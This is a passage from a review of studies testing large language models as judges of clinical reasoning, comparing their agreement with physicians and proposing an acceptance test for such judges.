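The experts and the judge may have used the same list of steps. One passage in the published paper describes experts deciding for themselves which steps a question required, but another describes them checking whether each prepared step was present. According to the preprint, the same ten people worked on both the steps and the human scoring. The high correlation therefore shows that a judge can recognize whether a given step is present, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would agree with physicians who would have reasoned through the case differently.

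It is also unclear whether the judge without expert steps was given the correct answer. The published paper lists the "answer" among its inputs, but the preprint does not. If this means the correct answer, then having it was not enough, and the benefit came from the experts' reasoning. In the exam study *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, by contrast, nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer. Such a difference would make sense because MedThink-Bench scores the explanation, and a correct final answer is weak evidence of a good explanation.

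The method measures coverage rather than accuracy. Llama's explanation of the pneumonia case wrongly called a white-cell count of 8,900 "slightly elevated" (the usual adult range is about 4,500 to 11,000), but the error did not lower its score. For the man with the knee replacement, an answer that recommends full-dose enoxaparin would lose credit for one step, the same as an answer that never mentions a dose.

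The judge also made mistakes in recognizing steps. Averaged over the twelve models, it credited 84% of the steps that the experts credited, and the experts agreed with 85% of the steps it credited. In one case it gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model had considered but later rejected.

A weak judge remains lenient even when it is given steps written by physicians. Seven larger judges gave Llama-3.3-70B's explanations average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models gave them 0.70 to 0.89. Grading with GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents, compared with about 62 hours for the experts. Physicians still have to write the steps, but researchers can then reuse them for any number of models.

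### Training on physicians' scores

Physicians can teach a judge their standard by scoring a small set of answers instead of writing out their reasoning. Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron this way, starting from the open model Qwen3-32B. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. They trained a separate set of these weights for each rubric.

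For each task, they trained on a fifth of the cases, or on two if there were fewer than ten, and tested on the rest. The training sets ranged from 2 to 46 cases. For the 19-point rubric, the training set was 93 scored answers to two cases. The next table shows agreement with physicians, with quadratic-weighted kappa in parentheses.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM conference cases (Bond score) | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) |
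| Emergency cases (Bond score) | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) |
| Diagnostic cases (19-point rubric) | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) |
| Consultation notes (R-IDEA) | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) |

Agreement rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and kappa rose on four of the five tasks. Neither measure isolates ordering, so some of PrecepTron's gain may come only from a change in how severely it grades. Comparing its AUC or rank correlation before and after training would show how much.

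PrecepTron preserved differences between groups. When it rescored the answers from five published studies, it reproduced their main findings, including how chatbots and senior physicians compared on R-IDEA.

### Why the mix of training examples matters

Most physician scores in these studies are high, so a judge can learn to give high scores to everything. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues divided each scale into thirds and repeated the answers from the less common thirds until all three were about equally frequent. They repeated no third more than five times, so a few rare answers could not dominate the training.

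On R-IDEA, nearly all of the improvement in kappa came from this balancing. Training without it gave a kappa of 0.51, no better than the untrained model's 0.54. The 0.72 reported earlier for balanced training is an average of three runs, while the 0.80 in the table comes from a single run.

On the other four tasks, balancing changed the average kappa by no more than 0.02 and sometimes lowered agreement by a few points. Skewed scores alone do not explain why only R-IDEA needed balancing, since physicians' scores for the NEJM conference cases were just as high on average. Still, a collapse is easy to miss if you look only at agreement, and balancing does little harm.

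For a new task, Buckley and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 scored answers from both weak and strong writers. Answers from one strong model would teach the judge little about recognizing poor ones. They also checked whether PrecepTron had merely learned to reward the style of AI-written answers, and found no sign of this when they removed those answers from the training data for the 19-point rubric.

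Training can also improve judges on yes-or-no items. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 52,209 verdicts by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. On answers by 11 models absent from the training data, training raised its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") from 0.777 to 0.826. GPT-5.1 reached 0.759, and two groups of physicians averaged 0.772 when compared with each other.

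This test was easier than PrecepTron's. The training and test answers seem to address the same 250 cases, so the judge had probably learned how physicians applied many of the same criteria. GPT-5.1 also scored lower partly because it graded more strictly, marking 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

### Examples and automatic prompt searches

Researchers usually cannot retrain a proprietary judge, but they can change its prompt. Buckley and colleagues tested two ways of changing the prompt with the untrained Qwen3-32B. Adding five physician-scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on R-IDEA from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that writes and tests new prompts automatically, lowered agreement on the Grey Matters cases from 72% to 63%. Neither method consistently improved agreement, although both used the same physician scores as the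 training.

GEPA selected prompts by how close the judge's scores came to the physicians' scores, and so did the prompt search in AI Consilium, which used mean absolute error. Such a search can succeed by shifting every score toward the physicians' average, without making the judge order the answers any better. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of incomplete answers, examples in the prompt likewise tended to make judges flag more answers, both complete and incomplete. A search could instead reward correctly ordered pairs of answers, but neither GEPA nor AI Consilium tried this.

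### Averaging three judges

If judges make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel out some of those errors. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists first agreed on their own diagnosis and reasoning for each case. The jury then scored 3,334 diagnoses by language models and ward doctors, using the panels' work as a reference.

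The panels scored 330 of these diagnoses, so the comparison with physicians uses only those. The jury and the panels both scored the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety from 1 to 5. The table shows how far the jury's average was below the panels', followed by rank correlations with the panels' scores.

| Measure | Jury's average below panels' | Best single judge | Jury | Jury after calibration |
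|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Alternatives | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The jury scored about a point more harshly than the panels and gave exactly the same score in only 20% to 32% of cases. Its ranking of the diagnoses matched much of the panels' ranking, but far from all of it, even though the diagnoses came from models of very different quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A second set of panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses with the same limited information as the jury. On those 30, the jury matched the first panels' ranking more closely than the second panels did, most clearly for reasoning.

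Averaging the judges' scores gave a correlation only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the best single judge's, which is within the margin of error. The judges agreed closely, so they also shared many errors. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a companion study, found no clear advantage in using the median over the mean, for the same reason. It also states that the jury did not have the panels' reasoning. This contradicts Rouillard and colleagues, so it is unclear how much the reference contained.

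Adding more judges could not have corrected one error, which came from missing information. A panel considered a treatment plan risky because the patient was young for a stroke, but the prompt did not include the patient's age.

Averaging several judges' scores can make them less accurate if most of the judges err in the same direction. When Buckley and colleagues averaged the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 on the 19-point rubric, agreement with physicians was 44%, compared with 68% for Gemini alone. Gemini's average score matched the physicians', but the other two models' averages were 15 to 17 percentage points lower. The mean of the three was therefore about 11 points below the physicians' average, just outside the 10-point margin for agreement.

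The South African jury seemed to do better than physicians on dangerous mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues counted how often another grader gave a safety score at least 3 points higher to a diagnosis that the first panel considered unsafe. The jury did this in 4.2% of cases and the second panels of physicians in 16.7%. These percentages are consistent with 4 of 95 cases and 2 of 12, so the second figure is very uncertain. The jury's harsh scoring also helped, since a judge that scored every diagnosis 1 for safety would never make this error.

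### Why calibration cannot separate ties

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury's severity with isotonic regression. This method replaces each judge score *x* with a new value *f(x)*, chosen to minimize

Σ (panel score − *f*(judge score))²

on the condition that *f* never decreases as the judge score rises. If physicians gave higher scores on average to answers with a 3 from the judge than to those with a 4, the method would merge the two into one value. The correction can stretch one part of the scale more than another, so it suits a judge whose severity varies along the scale.

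The lenient judge from the hundred-answer example shows the limits of this method. It gave a 5 to 48 excellent answers, which physicians also scored 5, and to 45 mediocre ones, which they scored 4. The best replacement for its 5s is the physicians' average for those 93 answers:

(48 × 5 + 45 × 4) / 93 = 4.52

The judge gave a 4 to two excellent and five mediocre answers, so each 4 becomes (2 × 5 + 5 × 4) / 7 = 4.29. The judge's average is now 4.50, the same as the physicians', so it is no longer lenient on average. But 48 excellent and 45 mediocre answers still share a score, and the AUC is still 0.53.

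The hospital results fit this account. Calibration eliminated the jury's average severity and raised quadratic-weighted kappa for reasoning from 0.40 to 0.50, while the rank correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.63. This small drop could be due to chance or to merged scores.

Calibration can still change the ranking of models, because models are ranked by their average scores. Suppose one model scores 1 and 5, and another scores 3 and 4. The second is ahead, with an average of 3.5 against 3. If calibration turns 1 into 3 and 3 into 3.5 but leaves 4 and 5 unchanged, the first model moves ahead, with an average of 4 against 3.75. For eight models in the hospital study, Kendall's tau between the jury's ranking and the panels' rose from 0.78 to 0.82 after calibration.

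### Turning one score into many items

In a checklist like HealthBench's, each yes-or-no item adds or subtracts points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. A short checklist for the man with the knee replacement might give 5 points for naming pulmonary embolism, 5 for requesting imaging and 4 for weighing at least one alternative, and subtract 6 for full-dose enoxaparin. The strong answer would earn all 14 points and the mediocre one −1. If the only items were naming pulmonary embolism and recommending an anticoagulant, both answers would get full marks.

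HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, matched physicians about as well as physicians matched each other. Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 of 0.709 for it. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would usually be right but would have a macro F1 of only 0.44. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on the same data, compared with 0.672 for individual physicians.

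These comparisons cover only 34 general criteria that recur across many conversations, not the specific items that physicians wrote for single conversations. A grader may treat the two differently. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific items but stricter on the general ones, so shifting all of one grader's scores by the same amount cannot make them comparable to the other's.

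### Do specific items improve ordering?

Farrow and colleagues tested how much it matters how detailed a checklist is, using 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions. Three judges graded each pair with a general rubric, with broad criteria written for the question, and with criteria that named the expected facts. The judges differed widely in how well they separated correct from false answers under the general rubric, but much less under the most specific criteria. This fits the idea that a detailed checklist supplies knowledge that a weaker judge lacks.

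Most of the benefit came from items that state a fact to check. On the hardest pairs, removing these items from the most specific criteria lowered the AUC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of tied pairs from 3.6% to 39%. The program that wrote these criteria had access to source material about the correct answer, so a checklist for a new case might do less well.

The difference was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria without knowing which errors the researchers would insert. Question-specific items gave an AUC of 0.61 and general items 0.54. More items also meant fewer ties. HealthBench Professional, which averages about two items per question, had far more ties than HealthBench, which averages more than eleven. But adding items unrelated to the error did not help.

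General items can also raise everyone's score. ClinConsensus has 30 items for each of 2,500 Chinese cases. The 11 models tested met 60.2% of the general items, such as those about communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the items about the clinical content of the case. ClinConsensus therefore gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 items, which is about how many the physicians' own answers met on average. This lowered the models' scores from 39.6–52.1% to 17.8–32.9%.

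The threshold makes the benchmark harder, but it cannot separate two answers that meet the same number of items. It also creates new ties, because 2,608 answers that met 8 or 9 items scored zero, the same as an answer that met none.

Badly written criteria can also hide differences between answers. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to look for flaws in the criteria of HealthBench Professional. The model flagged 29.6% of them as combining several requirements and 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid. If one criterion asks for both imaging and a dose adjusted for kidney function, a strict judge gives an answer with only one of the two no points, the same score as an answer with neither.

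Outside medicine, splitting a judgment into separate criteria has not always helped. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five grading methods on essays, biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. Giving the judge one complete rubric reduced its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges, while splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods. But the study measured error as distance from expert scores, so judging by separate criteria could have ranked the answers better and still produced a larger error.

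### Errors that no item mentions

A checklist can't cover every possible wrong dose or invented study, so Farrow and colleagues also tried checking an answer's claims against search results. For 380 HealthBench pairs in which the faulty and original answers had tied, a program split each answer into separate claims and looked for evidence on each. The program extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did best on errors that checklists handle badly, such as fabricated evidence and wrong doses.

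However, it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the claims may be real errors. The experiment shows that a search can find errors the checklist missed, but until someone checks the original answers, it doesn't show that a search would rank sound answers above faulty ones.

Even a well-written item leaves some borderline answers undecided. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 1.9% of criteria for the answers with the highest pass rates and on 38.5% for answers where fewer than half of the verdicts were "met". This gap is partly automatic, because near-unanimous verdicts leave little room for disagreement, but a weaker version of the pattern remained when they reduced this effect.

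### Finer scores and side-by-side comparison

Experiments outside medicine have shown that weighting each possible score by its probability can reveal differences that a single printed score hides. Clinical evidence for this method is lacking. Buckley and colleagues, Rouillard and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all compared judges' printed scores or verdicts with those of physicians.

The closest clinical evidence comes from averaging several judges' scores. Three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 have 13 possible averages instead of 5, and the hospital jury's unrounded average ordered diagnoses slightly better than any single judge. But the jury also combined different models, so it is unclear whether the finer scale or the mix of models helped. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests, has three judges each score accuracy, completeness and clarity, then averages the nine scores.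 This average can take 37 values, but clarity makes up a third of it, so a clear answer can gain points even when its reasoning is weak.

Running the same judge repeatedly can reveal hidden differences only if its scores vary between runs. Rouillard and colleagues had each jury member score three diagnoses 30 times. For two of the three, o3 gave the same safety score every time. Averaging those scores would add nothing, and probability-weighted scores would probably add very little.

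Side-by-side comparison also lacks a proper clinical test, which would have the same judge grade the same answers separately and in pairs, then compare both results with physicians' preferences. The audit of German clinical texts used different texts for the two formats, and its pairwise results were less reliable. Dev and colleagues add that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is no second answer or when the purpose requires a score on a scale.

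Using comparisons only to break ties saves few comparisons when nearly all the answers get the same score. The lenient judge in the hundred-answer example gave 93 answers a 5 and 7 a 4. Comparing every tied pair would take 4,299 comparisons, while comparing all the answers with each other would take 4,950.

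## When can a judge's scores be trusted?

LLM judges agree most with physicians when checking for specific items or comparing an answer with approved guidance. They usually agree less when grading diagnosis and planning. Even high agreement does not show that a judge can tell excellent reasoning from mediocre reasoning, so evaluators need to test that ability separately, in a way that fits how they intend to use the scores.

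### Structured tasks and complex reasoning

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of tasks, covering 49 studies. It reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as checking documentation, 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning such as diagnosis. The pattern is plausible, but each range mixes statistics that don't share a scale.

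The top range comes from four studies. One reports an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.818, and two report raw agreement of 82.2% and 92.4%. For the fourth, the review gives "93.1% usable", which seems to describe the generated documents rather than a judge's agreement. The bottom range combines an ICC of 0.47, macro F1 values of 0.57 to 0.71, and raw agreement of 64% to 68%.

Percent agreement tends to be higher than kappa because it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. On HealthBench, a grader that always answered "met" would agree with physicians 77% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Some of the gap between 0.93 and 0.47 may therefore come from the choice of statistic. The review also gives a range of 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning, but the 0.90 appears to come from a study that compared AI systems only with each other.

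Physicians also agree less with each other on reasoning tasks. In MedHELM, the jury of judges agreed with clinicians at an ICC of 0.47, and the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. The MedJUDGE review concludes that no judge design can overcome the limit set by this disagreement. That conclusion is too strong, because physicians disagree less when a question contains all the relevant details, and a consensus of several physicians is a steadier standard than one physician's score.

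The underlying studies are also limited. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts, and the others involved a median of three. None tested whether the judge took the individual patient's circumstances into account.

### The same raters on two tasks

A comparison within one study avoids the problem of mixed statistics. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and one physician graded 12 medical students. Each student had interviewed an actor playing a patient with chest pain, then explained the diagnosis and plan. The graders marked 55 history items and 19 items on diagnosis, plan and counseling as present or absent.

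| Measure | History | Diagnosis, plan and counseling |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, ChatGPT with physician | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Kappa, Gemini with physician | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Kappa, ChatGPT with Gemini | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| ICC of students' totals, ChatGPT with physician | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ICC of students' totals, Gemini with physician | 0.93 | 0.83 |

In both parts, the physician marked about two-thirds of the items as present, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the lower kappas. The published figures imply that each model disagreed with the physician on about 5% of the history items and 15% of the others, or roughly three items per student in each part.

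Three disputed items matter more in the second part because the students' totals varied less, with a standard deviation of 2 points for diagnosis, plan and counseling compared with 5 for history. Some disagreements cancel out in a total, but the ICC between ChatGPT and the physician was still only 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.86. The problem was not visible in the average scores, which were 13 of 19 points from the physician and 14 from both models.

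The study used only one physician, so it cannot show whether a second physician would have agreed with the first any better than the language model did. The rubric also measured whether the student mentioned an item, not how well the student reasoned.

A checklist does not guarantee high agreement either. *Using LLMs to Grade Clinical Reasoning for Medical Students* (Schiött, Ivegren et al., 2025) tested judges on 30 conversations between students and a robot that played a rheumatology patient. Despite the title, the checklist mainly covered whether the student had asked the expected questions. The best judge, o3-mini, had a kappa of 0.68 with the physicians' consensus.

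Individual physicians averaged 0.71, partly because their own grades had gone into the consensus. Before reconciliation, pairs of physicians had agreed on only 65% of the items. The checklist allowed "partially" as an answer, which may be one reason agreement was lower than on Nolan and Burke's history items.

### Two judges with high agreement

*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the highest kappas for a clinical judge, 0.852. Surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic had 1,285 exchanges with a virtual assistant about their procedures. Two physicians classified each exchange by whether the question was within the assistant's scope and whether the assistant handled it properly. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the same categories. Its prompt also contained approved clinical guidance, rules for borderline cases and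 worked examples.

The physicians considered 357 exchanges mishandled. The judge flagged 322 of them (90%), along with 50 of the 928 exchanges that the physicians accepted. A clinic that reviewed only the flagged exchanges would read 29% of the total and find 90% of the mishandled ones. In DeLucia and colleagues' study of incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of the answers to find the same share.

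The approved guidance probably explains part of this difference. Some of the assistant's errors may also have been easier to detect, because in some cases it found no answer.

The Mayo judge flagged 50 exchanges that the physicians accepted. In half of them, it marked the answer as incomplete or too general, so it was not simply lenient about detail. But because the physicians only decided whether an exchange was acceptable, the study does not show whether the judge could tell an excellent answer from an adequate one.

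*Evaluating clinical AI summaries with large language models as judges* (Croxford et al., 2025) tested judges on summaries of health records. Collaco and colleagues report that the study's best judge had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with human raters, and Pakull and colleagues report that the median difference in scores was zero.

Neither the median difference of zero nor the ICC of 0.818 shows how well the judge separated good summaries from each other. The lenient judge in the hundred-answer example also has a median difference of zero, and its ICC is high once the set includes plainly wrong answers. Interpreting the 0.818 requires knowing how much the summaries varied in quality.

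### Close to physicians on average

Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge on MedQADE, the German benchmark of short clinical answers by Philipp and colleagues. It nearly matched individual physicians, with a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709. Physicians and judges could both abstain if they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained in 19,000 ratings.

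The physicians' kappa of 0.709 leaves out the answers on which they abstained, while the judge's 0.694 leaves out none for that reason, so the comparison may even favor the physicians. The practical problem is that the judge didn't flag which of its verdicts were doubtful.

Agreement on MedQADE was high, but four of the five judges that had written some of the answers accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. According to the physicians, the three best models answered 66%, 57% and 43% of the questions correctly, so favoritism of that size could reverse the order of two neighboring models.

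In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues found that the best single judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, matched clinicians on four of eleven criteria. A weighted panel of judges matched them on five, but the researchers had chosen its weights using the same clinicians' scores.

A judge counted as matching the clinicians if, with 95% probability, its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs on a 1–5 scale. This measures how harshly the judge scores overall, not whether it can tell good reasoning from mediocre, so a judge that scored at random could pass if its average happened to be right.

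The same limitation affects Williams and colleagues' suggestion that judges recognize missing information better than irrelevant content. They based it on the judges' average scores, which were closer to the clinicians' for omissions, but similar averages don't show that the judges marked down the same answers. Fox and colleagues tested more directly whether judges notice missing information. They removed facts from notes, and their judges missed most of the omissions.

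Severity also changed with the language. When the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, the average gap between MedGemma's scores and the clinicians' grew by 0.24 points, while the gap for GPT-OSS shrank by 0.13. A judge validated in English may therefore need validating again before it grades answers in another language.

### What changes when a judge replaces the experts

In the German audit, Pakull and colleagues measured how often decisions would change if a judge replaced the experts. They tested six open models on four collections of texts from a university hospital. Each model used a plain prompt, one with detailed rules and one with graded examples. They also tested a majority vote of three models.

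For each grading format, the researchers then chose one judge that agreed well with the experts and compared its decisions with theirs.

| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring one text | 105 summaries of medical reports, 97 of nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed category | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choosing the better text | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
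| Detecting errors | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5–18% |

The 57.2% may partly reflect a difference in how strictly the judge and the experts score, rather than poor ranking by the judge, since many of the changes went in one direction. For example, the judge overrated the accuracy of report summaries by an average of 0.66 points. Experts also differed from one another, and the audit's benchmark for human error was 0.53 points on report summaries and 0.82 on nursing summaries.

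Every judge's average error on report summaries was significantly larger than the experts', even though chance-corrected agreement reached 0.87. That statistic penalizes small errors lightly because, like quadratic-weighted kappa, it gives large disagreements much more weight.

The winner changed least often, in 23% of pairs, when the question was which summary a human had written, and most often, in 54%, when the question was which summary was more clinically useful. These figures are imprecise because there were only 35 pairs. The low miss rate in the last row came with many false alarms.

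The judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous, but this is partly a result of how the audit measured divergence. It used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of scores and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If four experts all give a text a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1. If two experts give a 4 and two give a 5, the same judge's divergence is only 0.31. The judges' average error in points was actually slightly smaller where the experts agreed.

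Success in one format did not predict success in another. No prompt change improved results in all three formats for any model, and the majority vote had no clear advantage. Pakull and colleagues accept judges for comparing versions of a model under fixed conditions and for flagging texts for review, but not as the only evaluator.

The audit covered documents rather than diagnostic arguments, so it cannot show whether a judge would notice that a raised D-dimer does not confirm an embolism. It also left out proprietary models, which may do better.

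### An acceptance test

A judge of clinical reasoning should be tested on answers as close in quality as those it will have to tell apart. For example, three physicians could independently score a large set of answers, and the researchers could then select 100 excellent ones and 100 that are sound but mediocre. Plainly wrong answers should be analyzed separately, because including them raises most measures of agreement. The cases, language and prompt should match the intended use, and none of the answers should have been used to develop the prompt.

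The main result should be the AUC for distinguishing excellent from mediocre answers, reported separately for depth, logical rigor and contextual accuracy. At an AUC of 0.75, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.10 with 50 answers at each level and about ±0.05 with 200.

No study supports a universal AUC threshold for trusting a judge. A fair comparison is the AUC of a physician who scores the same answers but did not help set the standard. If that physician also fails to separate good from mediocre answers, the answers or the rubric may be unsuitable for the test.

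Researchers should also publish how often the judge and the physicians used each score, along with the share of tied pairs. This would show whether the judge's scores cluster near the top or in the middle of the scale, and whether the physicians' scores do too.

Matched pairs can then show which flaws the judge detects. Each pair consists of a strong answer and a copy with one change. For the man with the knee replacement, the copies could look like this:

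| What the pair tests | Change to the strong answer |
|---|---|
| Depth | Delete the reasons for doubting pneumonia and a heart attack |
| Logical rigor | State that the raised D-dimer confirms the embolism, but keep the request for imaging |
| Contextual accuracy | Recommend enoxaparin at the full dose instead of the reduced one |
| False alarms | Reword a sentence without changing its meaning or length |

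Physicians should confirm that each flawed copy is worse than the original and that the reworded copy is not. The judge should score each version in a separate call, and the report should count ties as well as wins and losses. If the scores followed the same pattern as in the experiment by Farrow and colleagues, where most pairs tied, 100 pairs per flaw would give a margin of error of about ±0.06 on the AUC.

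The last part of the test is to replace the physicians with the judge and count the decisions that change. The German audit did this, but the test should also replace the physicians with a second group of physicians. If the second group would change 30% of the decisions, a judge that changes 35% is not much worse.

Whether a judge's scores can be trusted depends on the decision they are used for. If a program accepted only answers with a 5, the lenient judge in the hundred-answer example would let through 45 of the 50 mediocre ones. But the same judge can rank two models correctly if it scores enough answers.

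The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues also proposes that changing the order of the answers should alter scores by less than 5%, and that the correlation between score and answer length should be below 0.2. The researchers describe these limits as starting points that still need validation. The correlation between physicians' own scores and answer length is a better guide than a fixed limit, because a longer answer may be more thorough.

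The physicians' time is the main expense. Williams and colleagues paid clinicians about $9.17 per answer, so having three of them score 200 answers would cost around $5,500 at Rwandan rates. Claude's evaluations in the same study cost about $0.12 each. A team has to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt, but it can reuse the physicians' scores.

### Which uses pass on present evidence?

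None of these studies ran the whole test, so any approval of a judge is provisional. The evidence best supports using judges to check whether specific information appears in a transcript. The judges in Nolan and Burke's study scored this almost as the physician did, which is good enough for practice feedback on history-taking. Their scores for diagnosis and plan are too uncertain to use in deciding which students pass.

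Using a judge to screen a patient-facing assistant is also reasonable if the judge has approved guidance to check against and physicians read the answers it flags. Physicians should also read a sample of the answers it passes, because in the study by Collaco and colleagues, 35 of the 913 exchanges that the judge passed (about 4%) were wrong. Without approved guidance, the judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study were no better than random selection at finding incomplete answers.

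Judges can also compare models whose average quality clearly differs. The evidence is strongest for judges that check for an expert's reasoning steps, as in MedThink-Bench, or that have learned from physicians' scores, as PrecepTron did. It is weaker when the models are close in quality or when one of them is from the same model family as the judge.

A judge's scores cannot be trusted for choosing the better of two good answers or for rewarding a model for excellent rather than adequate reasoning. Both uses require telling neighboring quality levels apart, and no study has shown that a judge can do this reliably for clinical reasoning.

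A judge's approval alone is more clearly inadequate grounds for releasing medical advice. Even with approved guidance, the Mayo judge passed about one in ten of the exchanges that physicians considered mishandled.
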